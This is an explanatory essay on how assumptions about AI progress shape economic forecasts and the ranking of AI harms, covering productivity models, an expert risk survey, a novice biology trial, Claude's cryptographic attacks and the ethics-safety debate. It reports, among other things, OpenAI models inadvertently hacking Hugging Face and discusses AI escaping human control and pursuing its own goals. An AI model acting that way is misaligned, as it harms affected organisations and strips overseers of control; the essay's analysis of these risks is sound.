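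The choice of evidence on time savings can be just as important. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's data on how people use its models. In both, the work within AI's reach accounted for 18–20% of wages. But experiments suggested that AI made tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times faster, while the usage data suggested 9 to 12 times. Using the higher figures raised the estimated gain from 0.06 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2. The usage figures are probably far too high for the whole economy, since people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well. Even economists writing for Anthropic's institute use gains about a quarter as large as an estimate from conversations with Claude.

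Those economists, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, separate better AI from faster adoption more clearly than Acemoglu's inputs do. To a first approximation, their formula is:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × AI's reach × use × gain per task

Reach is the share of work that AI can affect, and use is the share of that work that people do with it. Labour's share is 60%. The gain per task is in natural logarithms, so 0.30 means 35% more productive and 0.80 means more than twice as productive. The first and last rows below are the original modest and extreme scenarios for 2030, and the middle rows mix their inputs.

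| Case | Reach | Use | Gain per task | TFP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | +0.7% |
| Faster adoption only | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | +2.2% |
| Better AI only | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | +4.8% |
| Extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | +14.4% |

Faster adoption alone triples the gain and better AI alone multiplies it by almost seven, but together they multiply it by twenty. (The full model gives 13.4% for the extreme scenario.) A forecaster who holds AI's abilities fixed therefore also underestimates the gain from faster adoption.

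Korinek and colleagues also found direct evidence that many people hold a static view. In August 2026, they asked 10,980 American adults when AI would match skilled professionals at various tasks. Twenty-seven percent answered "never" for building a working software product, and 19% did so even for writing routine business emails and documents.

### Why Acemoglu has kept his forecast

Acemoglu uses low inputs mainly because the early experiments tested easy tasks. Writing a short business document has a clear goal, and a reader can quickly judge the result. Diagnosing a patient is harder, and he argued in Fortune (2024) that AI would need to be much more reliable before it could help doctors much. He told the magazine in June 2026 that the economy doesn't contain many of the tasks researchers have tested, as Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü profesör uyardı* reports. In that interview he estimated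 that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.55% over ten years and GDP by 1% to 1.5%. GDP rises more because companies also invest in more equipment.

Acemoglu also expects slow adoption and, like Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. Only half of factories and homes used electricity four decades after the first central power stations opened. In his 2026 essay, he gave an example of the reliability problem from his own work. He has dictated to speech recognition software since 1997, and a recent version has a claimed accuracy of 99%, but errors in the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every letter.

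The essay keeps the forecast from two years earlier that AI will take over about 5% of what people do within ten years. Acemoglu calls the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. He concedes that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks the forecast is holding up because he sees few applications that businesses can easily adopt.

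That defence changes what the forecast depends on. Acemoglu's method assumes that by the end of the 2020s, companies will have automated about a quarter of the work AI can do. If the surprising progress has raised the share of work AI can do from 20% to 40%, companies would automate 10% of work instead of 5%, and the forecast should double. Acemoglu could reply that the additional tasks will take longer to reach workplaces, or that AI is still too unreliable to do them. The first reply would make slow adoption the main reason for his forecast and bring him close to the normal technology view. The second is a claim about AI's abilities that new models could overturn. He doesn't rule out much larger gains, but thinks they would require systems close to AGI.

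### Models in which AI can do more and more

Other economists build AI's improvement into their models. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine would need. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially.

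The outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it doesn't, there are always harder tasks left for people. In Korinek and Suh's "business as usual" scenario, machines take on 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy grows by about 2% a year, much as it has for a century. If there is a maximum, machines eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh assume this happens within 20 years in one scenario and 5 years in another, to match the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth then settles at 18% a year.

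This is nine times the usual rate, but the 18% comes from a formula with no term for how clever AI is:

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ aversion to uneven consumption = (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 18%

Labour normally limits growth, because a factory owner who buys more machines still needs people to run them. Once machines can do every task, adding machines always raises output proportionally, and that output can be used to build more machines. AI's progress determines when the economy reaches this stage, but how fast it then grows depends on how quickly capital can produce more capital. If each unit of capital produced 0.25 units of output a year instead of 0.50, growth would be 5.5%. Korinek and Suh also show that growth eventually stops if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals.

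*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, has AI improve as computing grows. AI can automate only an initial share of tasks until computing reaches a threshold. After that, every tenfold increase in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, automates the same additional share until AI can do all tasks. If AI started with 10% of tasks and needed five tenfold increases to reach 100%, each would add 18 percentage points. The extra output from automation pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

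*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in this model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. In the model, displaced workers move immediately to the tasks that AI can't do, so those tasks limit growth less than one might expect. When Potlogea and Ho prevented workers from moving, made investors uncertain about AI's future and weakened the incentive to invest, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

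*GATE* assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything, so it can't be evidence that this will happen. It also leaves out the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A single imaginary planner decides how the whole world invests, and automates a task whenever the benefits exceed the costs. With the default settings, this planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap between this and actual spending, and they take it as some evidence that the world invests too little. A fault in the model seems more likely, since no economy could easily redirect so much of its output in a year. *GATE* also makes a static assumption, that the list of tasks never changes and people never invent new kinds of work.

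Someone can reject the static view of AI without accepting growth rates like these. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because GDP responds to new technology slowly and unpredictably. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable expectation.

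### What the productivity figures can't yet tell us

US labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish report on the official figures. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth slowed while AI improved rapidly and more people used it.

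The figures look more favourable to AI over a longer period. Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. This 0.7-point increase is almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel predicted from AI, but AI can't explain all of it because the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. Labour productivity also rises when companies give workers more equipment, an effect excluded from total factor productivity (TFP), which is what Acemoglu forecasts.

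The effect Acemoglu predicts, about 0.07 percentage points a year, is too small to find in such data. Statisticians recently revised a single quarter's annualised growth by ten times as much, from 1.4% to 2.1%. In the third quarter of 2025, productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 points, more than four times Acemoglu's annual effect, because they miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the country.

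Larger forecasts are also hard to test this early. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By their formula, this would have raised TFP by only 0.25% to 0.4% in total. Their three scenarios start with the same values for both shares in 2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. One would therefore expect a few years of modest growth at the start of any of them.

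By 2030 the scenarios would be much easier to tell apart. GDP would be growing by 15.4% a year in the extreme scenario and 5.4% in the middle one, both faster than the 4.7% reached at the height of the dot-com boom. In the modest scenario it would be growing by 2.4% instead of 2%, which would still be easy to mistake for an ordinary good year.

*GATE*'s default settings can be tested sooner, because they imply growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Lower growth that year would count against those settings, but not against the idea that AI will be able to do more and more tasks. Users can delay the boom by raising the amount of computing the model assumes full automation requires.

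## How does the assumption decide which harms look urgent?

Anyone who ranks AI's harms faces the same choice as the economists, because the ranking depends on how much each harm is likely to change. A harm is more urgent if it does more damage now, but also if it is growing, is likely to happen, can't be undone, or takes a long time to prepare for. People who take the static view assume that harms won't grow, so they rank them mostly by the damage they do today.

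### Two harms over ten years

Suppose harm A does 100 units of damage a year and stays constant, while harm B does only 5 but may double every year. Over ten years, A does 1,000 units of damage. If B doubles every year, it does 2,560 units in the tenth year alone and 5,115 in total. If B stays constant, it does 50 in total, so on the static view A is 20 times as important as B.

Someone who is unsure whether B will double can weight the two outcomes by their probabilities. If *p* is the chance of doubling, then

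B's expected cost = 5,115*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 5,065*p*

This exceeds A's 1,000 once *p* passes about 19%, so a person can think B will probably stay small and still have good reason to worry more about it than about A.

The answer depends heavily on how far ahead one looks, since half of B's ten-year total comes in the tenth year. Over five years, B's total would be at most 155, against 500 for A. The answer also depends on how long the growth lasts. If B doubled five times and then levelled off, its total over the decade would be 955, slightly less than A's.

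Present harms can grow too, and this changes the comparison a good deal.

| Case | A's total | B's total if it doubles yearly | Chance of doubling at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, A constant | 1,000 | 5,115 | 19% |
| Ten years, A grows by 10% a year | 1,594 | 5,115 | 30% |
| Ten years, A grows by 20% a year | 2,596 | 5,115 | 50% |
| Five years, A constant | 500 | 155 | B never overtakes A |

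The dynamic view gives no general reason to treat the harms AI already causes as less urgent. If more and more organisations use a faulty system, the damage can grow by 20% a year even if AI doesn't improve.

The time needed to prepare matters most for harms that grow. Suppose protection against B takes five years to build and then works perfectly. If work starts at once, B causes 155 units of harm before the protection is ready. If people wait until B causes more harm each year than A, they start in the sixth year, finish at the end of the tenth and suffer the full 5,115 units. Each year of delay on A adds the same 100 units. People who hold the normal technology view expect longer warnings than those who hold the rapid transformation view, so they have less reason to act before a harm appears.

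Some feared harms cost nothing yet, so doubling their current cost still gives zero. Their expected cost is instead the size of the disaster multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of a disaster costing 10,000 during the decade has an expected cost of 1,000, the same as A's. Someone with a static view would consider only the chance of today's AI causing it, which may be tiny. If people could never recover from the disaster, its cost would also continue past the tenth year, where this calculation stops.

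One alternative is to match the response to the kind of harm instead of ranking all harms on one scale. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese researchers with contributors from several other countries, recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and long-term monitoring for harms that build up slowly, as in employment and education. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before anyone uses the system.

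### What the sum leaves out

A total harm of 100 units could be a small nuisance for millions of people or ruin for a few thousand. If those few thousand are already poor or badly treated, many people would give their losses extra weight. The total doesn't reflect these differences, or whether the people harmed are the ones who gain from the technology.

The two sides of the comparison also rest on different kinds of evidence. Someone can estimate A's 100 from complaints, court cases and hospital records, but the 19% for B is a judgement. That is a fair reason to trust the figure for A more, but not to treat B's growth as zero, which is also a guess and may be a worse one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence for policy should include predictions from modelling, simulation, historical comparison and deliberate attempts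 to make systems fail, as well as harms already observed.

Finally, a large harm isn't always the best one to work on, because there may be no good way to reduce it. If B has a 19% chance of doubling, the two harms have about the same expected cost. Suppose a well-tested rule would halve A, while the best research anyone can propose would reduce B by a tenth. The rule would save 500 units and the research about 100, so a government that could afford only one should choose the rule. A cheap and effective defence against B could easily change that choice.

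### What 272 experts expected

Nobody has figures this precise for real harms from AI, and the nearest substitute is expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel of 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

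For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new protections against AI's risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

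These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to rush | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
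| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. Even with pragmatic mitigations, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance. Three of the risks in the table were above 10%, as were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

The order of the top five means very little, because their scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The experts also didn't agree on priorities. When all of them could choose the three risks that concerned them most, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity.

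MIT's online summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, first gives the result about 18 risks, then adds that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues are more cautious in the full paper, where they explain that the percentages summarise beliefs and that slightly different wording on the severity scale could have moved some risks across the 10% line. They also warn against inferring that at least one catastrophe is very likely, since the same event could count under several risks.

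There are good reasons to think the percentages are too high. Some of the experts volunteered for the study, and people who choose to specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were considering events that kill at least 800 million people, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The scale is also awkward because it puts a financial loss of $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the mitigations, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

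The study also can't show how much of the concern comes from expecting better AI, because nobody asked the experts how much they expected AI to improve. Their comments suggest they made different assumptions. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet and thought companies wouldn't release any that could. The question covered harm up to 2030, but this answer is mostly about the systems of 2025. Another expert expected that by 2030 AI could complete engineering tasks that take people 40 to 80 hours, which would make long and sophisticated cyberattacks possible. The published averages combine both kinds of answer.

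### Six harms on three views

The table below ranks six harms under each view, based on the earlier factors. Individuals may weigh the factors differently, and no one has surveyed people who hold each view to check the rankings.

| Harm | Static view | Normal technology view | Rapid transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | High: it already affects people's lives | High: it grows as more organisations use AI to make decisions | Middle: it grows, but other harms may grow faster |
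| Misinformation | Middle: there is plenty of it, with modest measured effects | Middle: better AI could reduce errors but help propagandists | Middle to high: AI may become far more persuasive |
| Job loss | Low: AI has replaced few whole jobs | Middle: large in the end, but spread over decades | High: AI may also take the new jobs |
| Cyberattacks | High: AI systems already break into computers | High: attackers can adopt AI faster than their victims | High: there is little time to prepare |
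| Biological weapons | Low: today's AI seems to give novices limited help | Low to middle: materials and laboratory skill remain obstacles | High: better AI may remove some obstacles, and the harm could be enormous |
| Loss of human control | Lowest: today's systems are too limited | Low to middle: people can limit what they let AI do | Highest: people might never regain control |

Discrimination comes near the top of a static ranking because its victims already exist and researchers can study them. One member of the Delphi panel gave the example of formulas that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some overestimate it in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to get a transplant. The formulas are ordinary statistics, but an AI system can make the same kind of error. Another panel member expected at least substantial harm from AI discrimination within five years and gave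 a 30% chance of severe harm, because companies are quickly adopting AI for hiring, credit, insurance and healthcare. That harm would come from the spread of AI that already exists. On the rapid transformation view, discrimination may rank lower even as the harm expected from it rises.

Misinformation shows that a harm can shrink as AI improves. Saeri and colleagues' category of false information covers AI's unintentional mistakes, and more reliable models could make fewer of them. The study counts deliberate propaganda separately, and 22.1% of the experts included it among their three main concerns. A more persuasive model could make that problem worse. Someone who takes the static view assumes that neither problem will change, so they could easily overestimate the harm from mistakes and underestimate the harm from propaganda. Misinformation isn't higher on the static ranking because the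 predicted wave of election fakes hasn't had a clear effect so far.

Job loss moves further up the table than most of the other harms. In May 2026 Thompson noted that unemployment was still under 5% and that radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace, had rising employment and wages. He also quoted François Chollet as saying that AI could not perform a single job from 2022 from start to finish. On that evidence, a static ranking can reasonably put job loss low. On the normal technology view, the harm is real but familiar. Engines eventually eliminated most farm work, and the workers suffered in the short run while other jobs appeared. On the rapid transformation view, strong AGI could also take the jobs that displaced workers would move into.

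Cyberattacks rank high on every view, though for different reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. This damage has already happened, so taking it seriously requires no assumption about future AI. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reproduces a report on the letter.

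Some of these companies sell security products as well as AI, so they may benefit from the alarm. But OpenAI also restricted its own product. Less than a week after the letter, it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Someone who expects AI to keep improving has reason to worry about the short time left to prepare, as well as the damage AI has already done.

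Disagreement is widest over loss of human control. The Delphi experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and 9% with mitigations. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did something their makers hadn't intended. On the static view, this was an accident, and OpenAI should repair the fault and compensate anyone it harmed. On the normal technology view, it is also a reason to give AI agents fewer permissions. On the rapid transformation view, it is an early and fairly harmless example of a problem that people may be unable to correct once AI is better than they are at planning, hacking and research.

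### A laboratory trial with novices

The low static ranking for biological weapons depends on how much present AI can help someone without training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had to choose their own methods and materials.

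The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that isn't statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but that difference wasn't quite significant either.

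The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62 times. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

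The trial shows much less about later models, although the reasons people failed offer some clues. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Better models could plausibly correct that within a year or two. Other problems came from manual work, such as keeping samples free of contamination, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Better reasoning may not help much with these manual tasks. People also didn't always use the AI well. For example, 40% of those who had it never uploaded a photograph for it to examine.

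These clues partly support the normal technology view, on which a lack of practical skill limits what people can do with a capable model. But they also show why nobody should treat the 5.2% as permanent. Hong and colleagues write that policy on biological risk "cannot be a static determination based on current models". They mention newer systems that specialise in biology and make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and they expect novices to become better at using AI. However, their participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone planning an attack would first have to obtain.

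Companies have since had to judge stronger models without a repeat of this trial. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) says Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the one for existing weapons. Two months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

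### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is almost the opposite case, because AI succeeded there but caused no damage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks discovered by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview.

The more important attack was on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK's designers had built it to resist future quantum computers and entered it in a US government competition for new standards. Experts had examined it for two years. Claude, working with a researcher who didn't specialize in this kind of cryptography, found and checked a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

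The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. The designers could restore the original security by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. They withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

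The other attack was on AES, the most widely used method of its kind for encrypting data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full method is. Claude made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack would still need an impossible amount of data and doesn't work on the full ten rounds.

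No one was using HAWK, and AES remained secure, so neither discovery caused any immediate damage. On the static view, they hardly count as harms. If anything, they did some good, since Claude found HAWK's weakness before banks or governments depended on it. The case for urgency depends on AI's growing abilities. Anthropic says that only a year earlier, language models couldn't break the most basic ciphers. Its evidence also includes a broader test. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a set of 191 cryptographic tasks, five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones.

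The HAWK result is more informative about later models than the biology trial is. Once a model has found an attack like this, developers can expect its successors to be at least as capable, unless they deliberately restrict them. A failure doesn't show that later models will also fail, as the ARC-AGI scores showed. Testers may even underestimate the model they have. In its first runs on AES, Claude gave up and reported that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that AI couldn't improve on the best human attack.

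The success doesn't prove that AI will break the encryption people use every day, since full AES may have no practical weakness for even a far better model to find. But the chance matters because replacing a widely used method is slow. The effort to agree on signatures and encryption that can resist quantum computers has already taken nearly ten years. Checking an attack can also take much longer than finding one. Claude took a week to find the improved attack on AES, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct.

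## Is it right to give weight to AI that does not yet exist?

Nobody was relying on HAWK, so the main reason to worry about Claude's attack on it is what later models might do. Many philosophers and campaigners object to this kind of reasoning, arguing that it treats guesses as facts, assumes that technology alone decides what happens and repeats the boasts of companies that sell AI. Their most common complaint is that it draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Someone who fully expects AI to improve can still make these objections, so they are mostly arguments for the static view as a method of judging only what people can already observe.

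### From "if" to "then"

The best-known version of the first objection was about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules. In the 2000s its promoters talked of immortality and of machines that could read thoughts, and ethicists debated whether people would have a right to them. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that these debates misleadingly turned a remote possibility into a present duty. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But some enthusiasts went from this to claiming that anyone who questions research on immortality today is complicit in murder.

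Two of Nordmann's examples were about AI. Some futurologists had proposed changing criminal law so that courts could hold increasingly independent machines responsible for their actions. In 2006 Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could safely assume human-level AI would not exist by 2050, so the possibility was important to consider. Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to spend time on it. He contrasted this with global warming, where people made sure the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it.

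This is right as a point about reasoning, and "we can't rule it out" is still not a good argument. But the AI examples now look much more plausible than immortality. Agents work for long periods without supervision, and people who expect further progress can point to measurements, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete. Sceptics can examine those measurements, much as they could examine the evidence for warming.

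Nordmann also thought ethicists should examine a vision of the future if it already guides funded research. He wanted them to ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about the future, instead of asking what the future will bring. The automation of AI research clearly qualifies, since the largest AI companies are spending heavily to achieve it. On Nordmann's terms, people can ask now whether a company should hand its research over to AI, without estimating the chance that it will succeed. His approach gives them much less reason to prepare for the consequences of success, which is a serious gap if the preparations take years.

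### Does technology decide the outcome?

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp accuse people who talk about AGI of technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path and society has to adapt. They argue that AGI begins as speculation and becomes a condition that every policy has to fit. Governments then ask how to align superintelligence with human values instead of asking which AI systems people want and who should build them. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as inevitable.

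A review of research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, partly supports this criticism. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of scholarly work in September 2024 and reviewed 81 papers. They found bold claims with little support, and not much about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness or some other mental state. One stipulated that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. But the review covered only peer-reviewed papers, and Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so they may have missed some of the better arguments as well as the worse ones.

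Critics can fairly charge people with determinism if they deduce AI's social effects from its abilities alone, as Kokotajlo did in 2021 with poor results. The charge is odd against people who want to delay or prevent AGI, because asking for a delay makes sense only if people can choose. It also doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who think institutions will largely determine AI's effects.

Müller and Spielkamp also object to the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose a project reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Counting 100 trillion people who might live later adds another 100 million, which ranks the project above almost any hospital or law against discrimination. The result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability and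 an enormous population, and nobody can check either number. Müller and Spielkamp add that such calculations leave out dignity and human rights, so they favour one kind of moral theory while appearing neutral.

This is a strong objection to longtermism, but it weakens the case for thinking about future AI much less. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) accepts the longtermist argument but thinks advocates should use it less, because a threat to people alive today is reason enough to act. The earlier comparison of two harms over ten years didn't count future generations either. Someone who believes in rights can also refuse to violate them whatever the calculated total, and use estimates only to choose among the remaining options.

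The linguist Emily Bender (2026) raises a more basic difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence*. She argues that people use the term "AI" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, present or soon to come, when it doesn't. If so, "Is AI changing fast?" has no single answer, and progress in language models is weak evidence of progress in face recognition. Forecasters can meet this objection by naming a system and an ability. For example, people can test the claim that language-model agents may soon complete week-long software projects, but "AI will soon surpass us" is too vague to test.

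### Who gains from the warnings?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". An essay in Undark asked why the people who profit from AI were leading the calls to worry about it. One suggested answer was that talking about a hypothetical threat is much less of a burden to them than dealing with the harm they already cause.

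Müller and Spielkamp argue that the threat of superintelligence is convenient for investors because worrying about it costs them nothing in the near term, unlike a rule on energy use or working conditions. They reason that if superintelligence stays under control, a company's profits are safe, and if it escapes and kills everyone, profits no longer matter.

Ethicists can add to the hype about a technology even if they have nothing to sell, because solemnly discussing its dangers makes it seem powerful. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) noticed that nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate about its predicted uses. Nordmann and Rip also thought ethicists were mostly overlooking real changes, such as electrical brain stimulation, which helps people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods.

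Commercial interests can favour different forecasts, however. Häggström describes a third camp, the accelerationists, who include the investor Marc Andreessen and whose main fear is that safety rules will hold AI back. People who invest in AI may gain from persuading the public that it is immensely powerful, and also from persuading legislators that it is harmless. It is more useful to look at what a warning costs the company that gives it. Signing a statement costs almost nothing, whereas OpenAI presumably lost some sales when it limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities in August 2026.

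### The quarrel of 2023

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the complaint about attention in WIRED on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her target was effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good through evidence and calculation and includes many longtermists. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Gebru (2022) argued that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems.

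The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It attracted more than 30,000 signatures. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), it also angered researchers who were trying to reduce the harm AI does, because they thought it dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the damage the industry was already doing. In June, Nature published an editorial telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

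The public debate soon had two camps. "AI ethics" meant work on bias, privacy, labour and other present harms, and "AI safety" meant work on powerful future systems that people might be unable to control. Bristow and colleagues describe separate origins for the two. AI ethics grew out of research on algorithmic bias and the social study of science. AI safety has its roots in mid-20th-century problems of control theory, and many of its present members joined because they feared extinction. In many cases the two groups had never had much to do with each other, so it can be misleading to call the division a schism, as some writers do, because the word suggests that a single community split in two.

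Bristow and colleagues think AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers really do disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Evidence about AI's progress could narrow the disagreement over likelihood, but it can't settle whose interests should come first.

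Häggström, who is closer to AI safety, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. AI safety researchers may still have treated the other camp badly. According to Bristow and colleagues, people working on algorithmic harm struggled for years to get attention and funding, and some suffered professionally for raising the subject. AI safety researchers may have had less need to ask their rivals to step aside because they already had money and influential friends.

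Several researchers have tried to bridge the division between AI ethics and AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, observe that people can attack the other camp, avoid the subject, or share conferences without engaging with each other's arguments. They recommend "critical bridging", in which the camps work on shared problems and stay open about what they can't agree on. To find such problems, they compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. Both fields study misuse, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what an AI system does. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm needs an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher needs one that helps monitor and control the model, but the same advance might help both.

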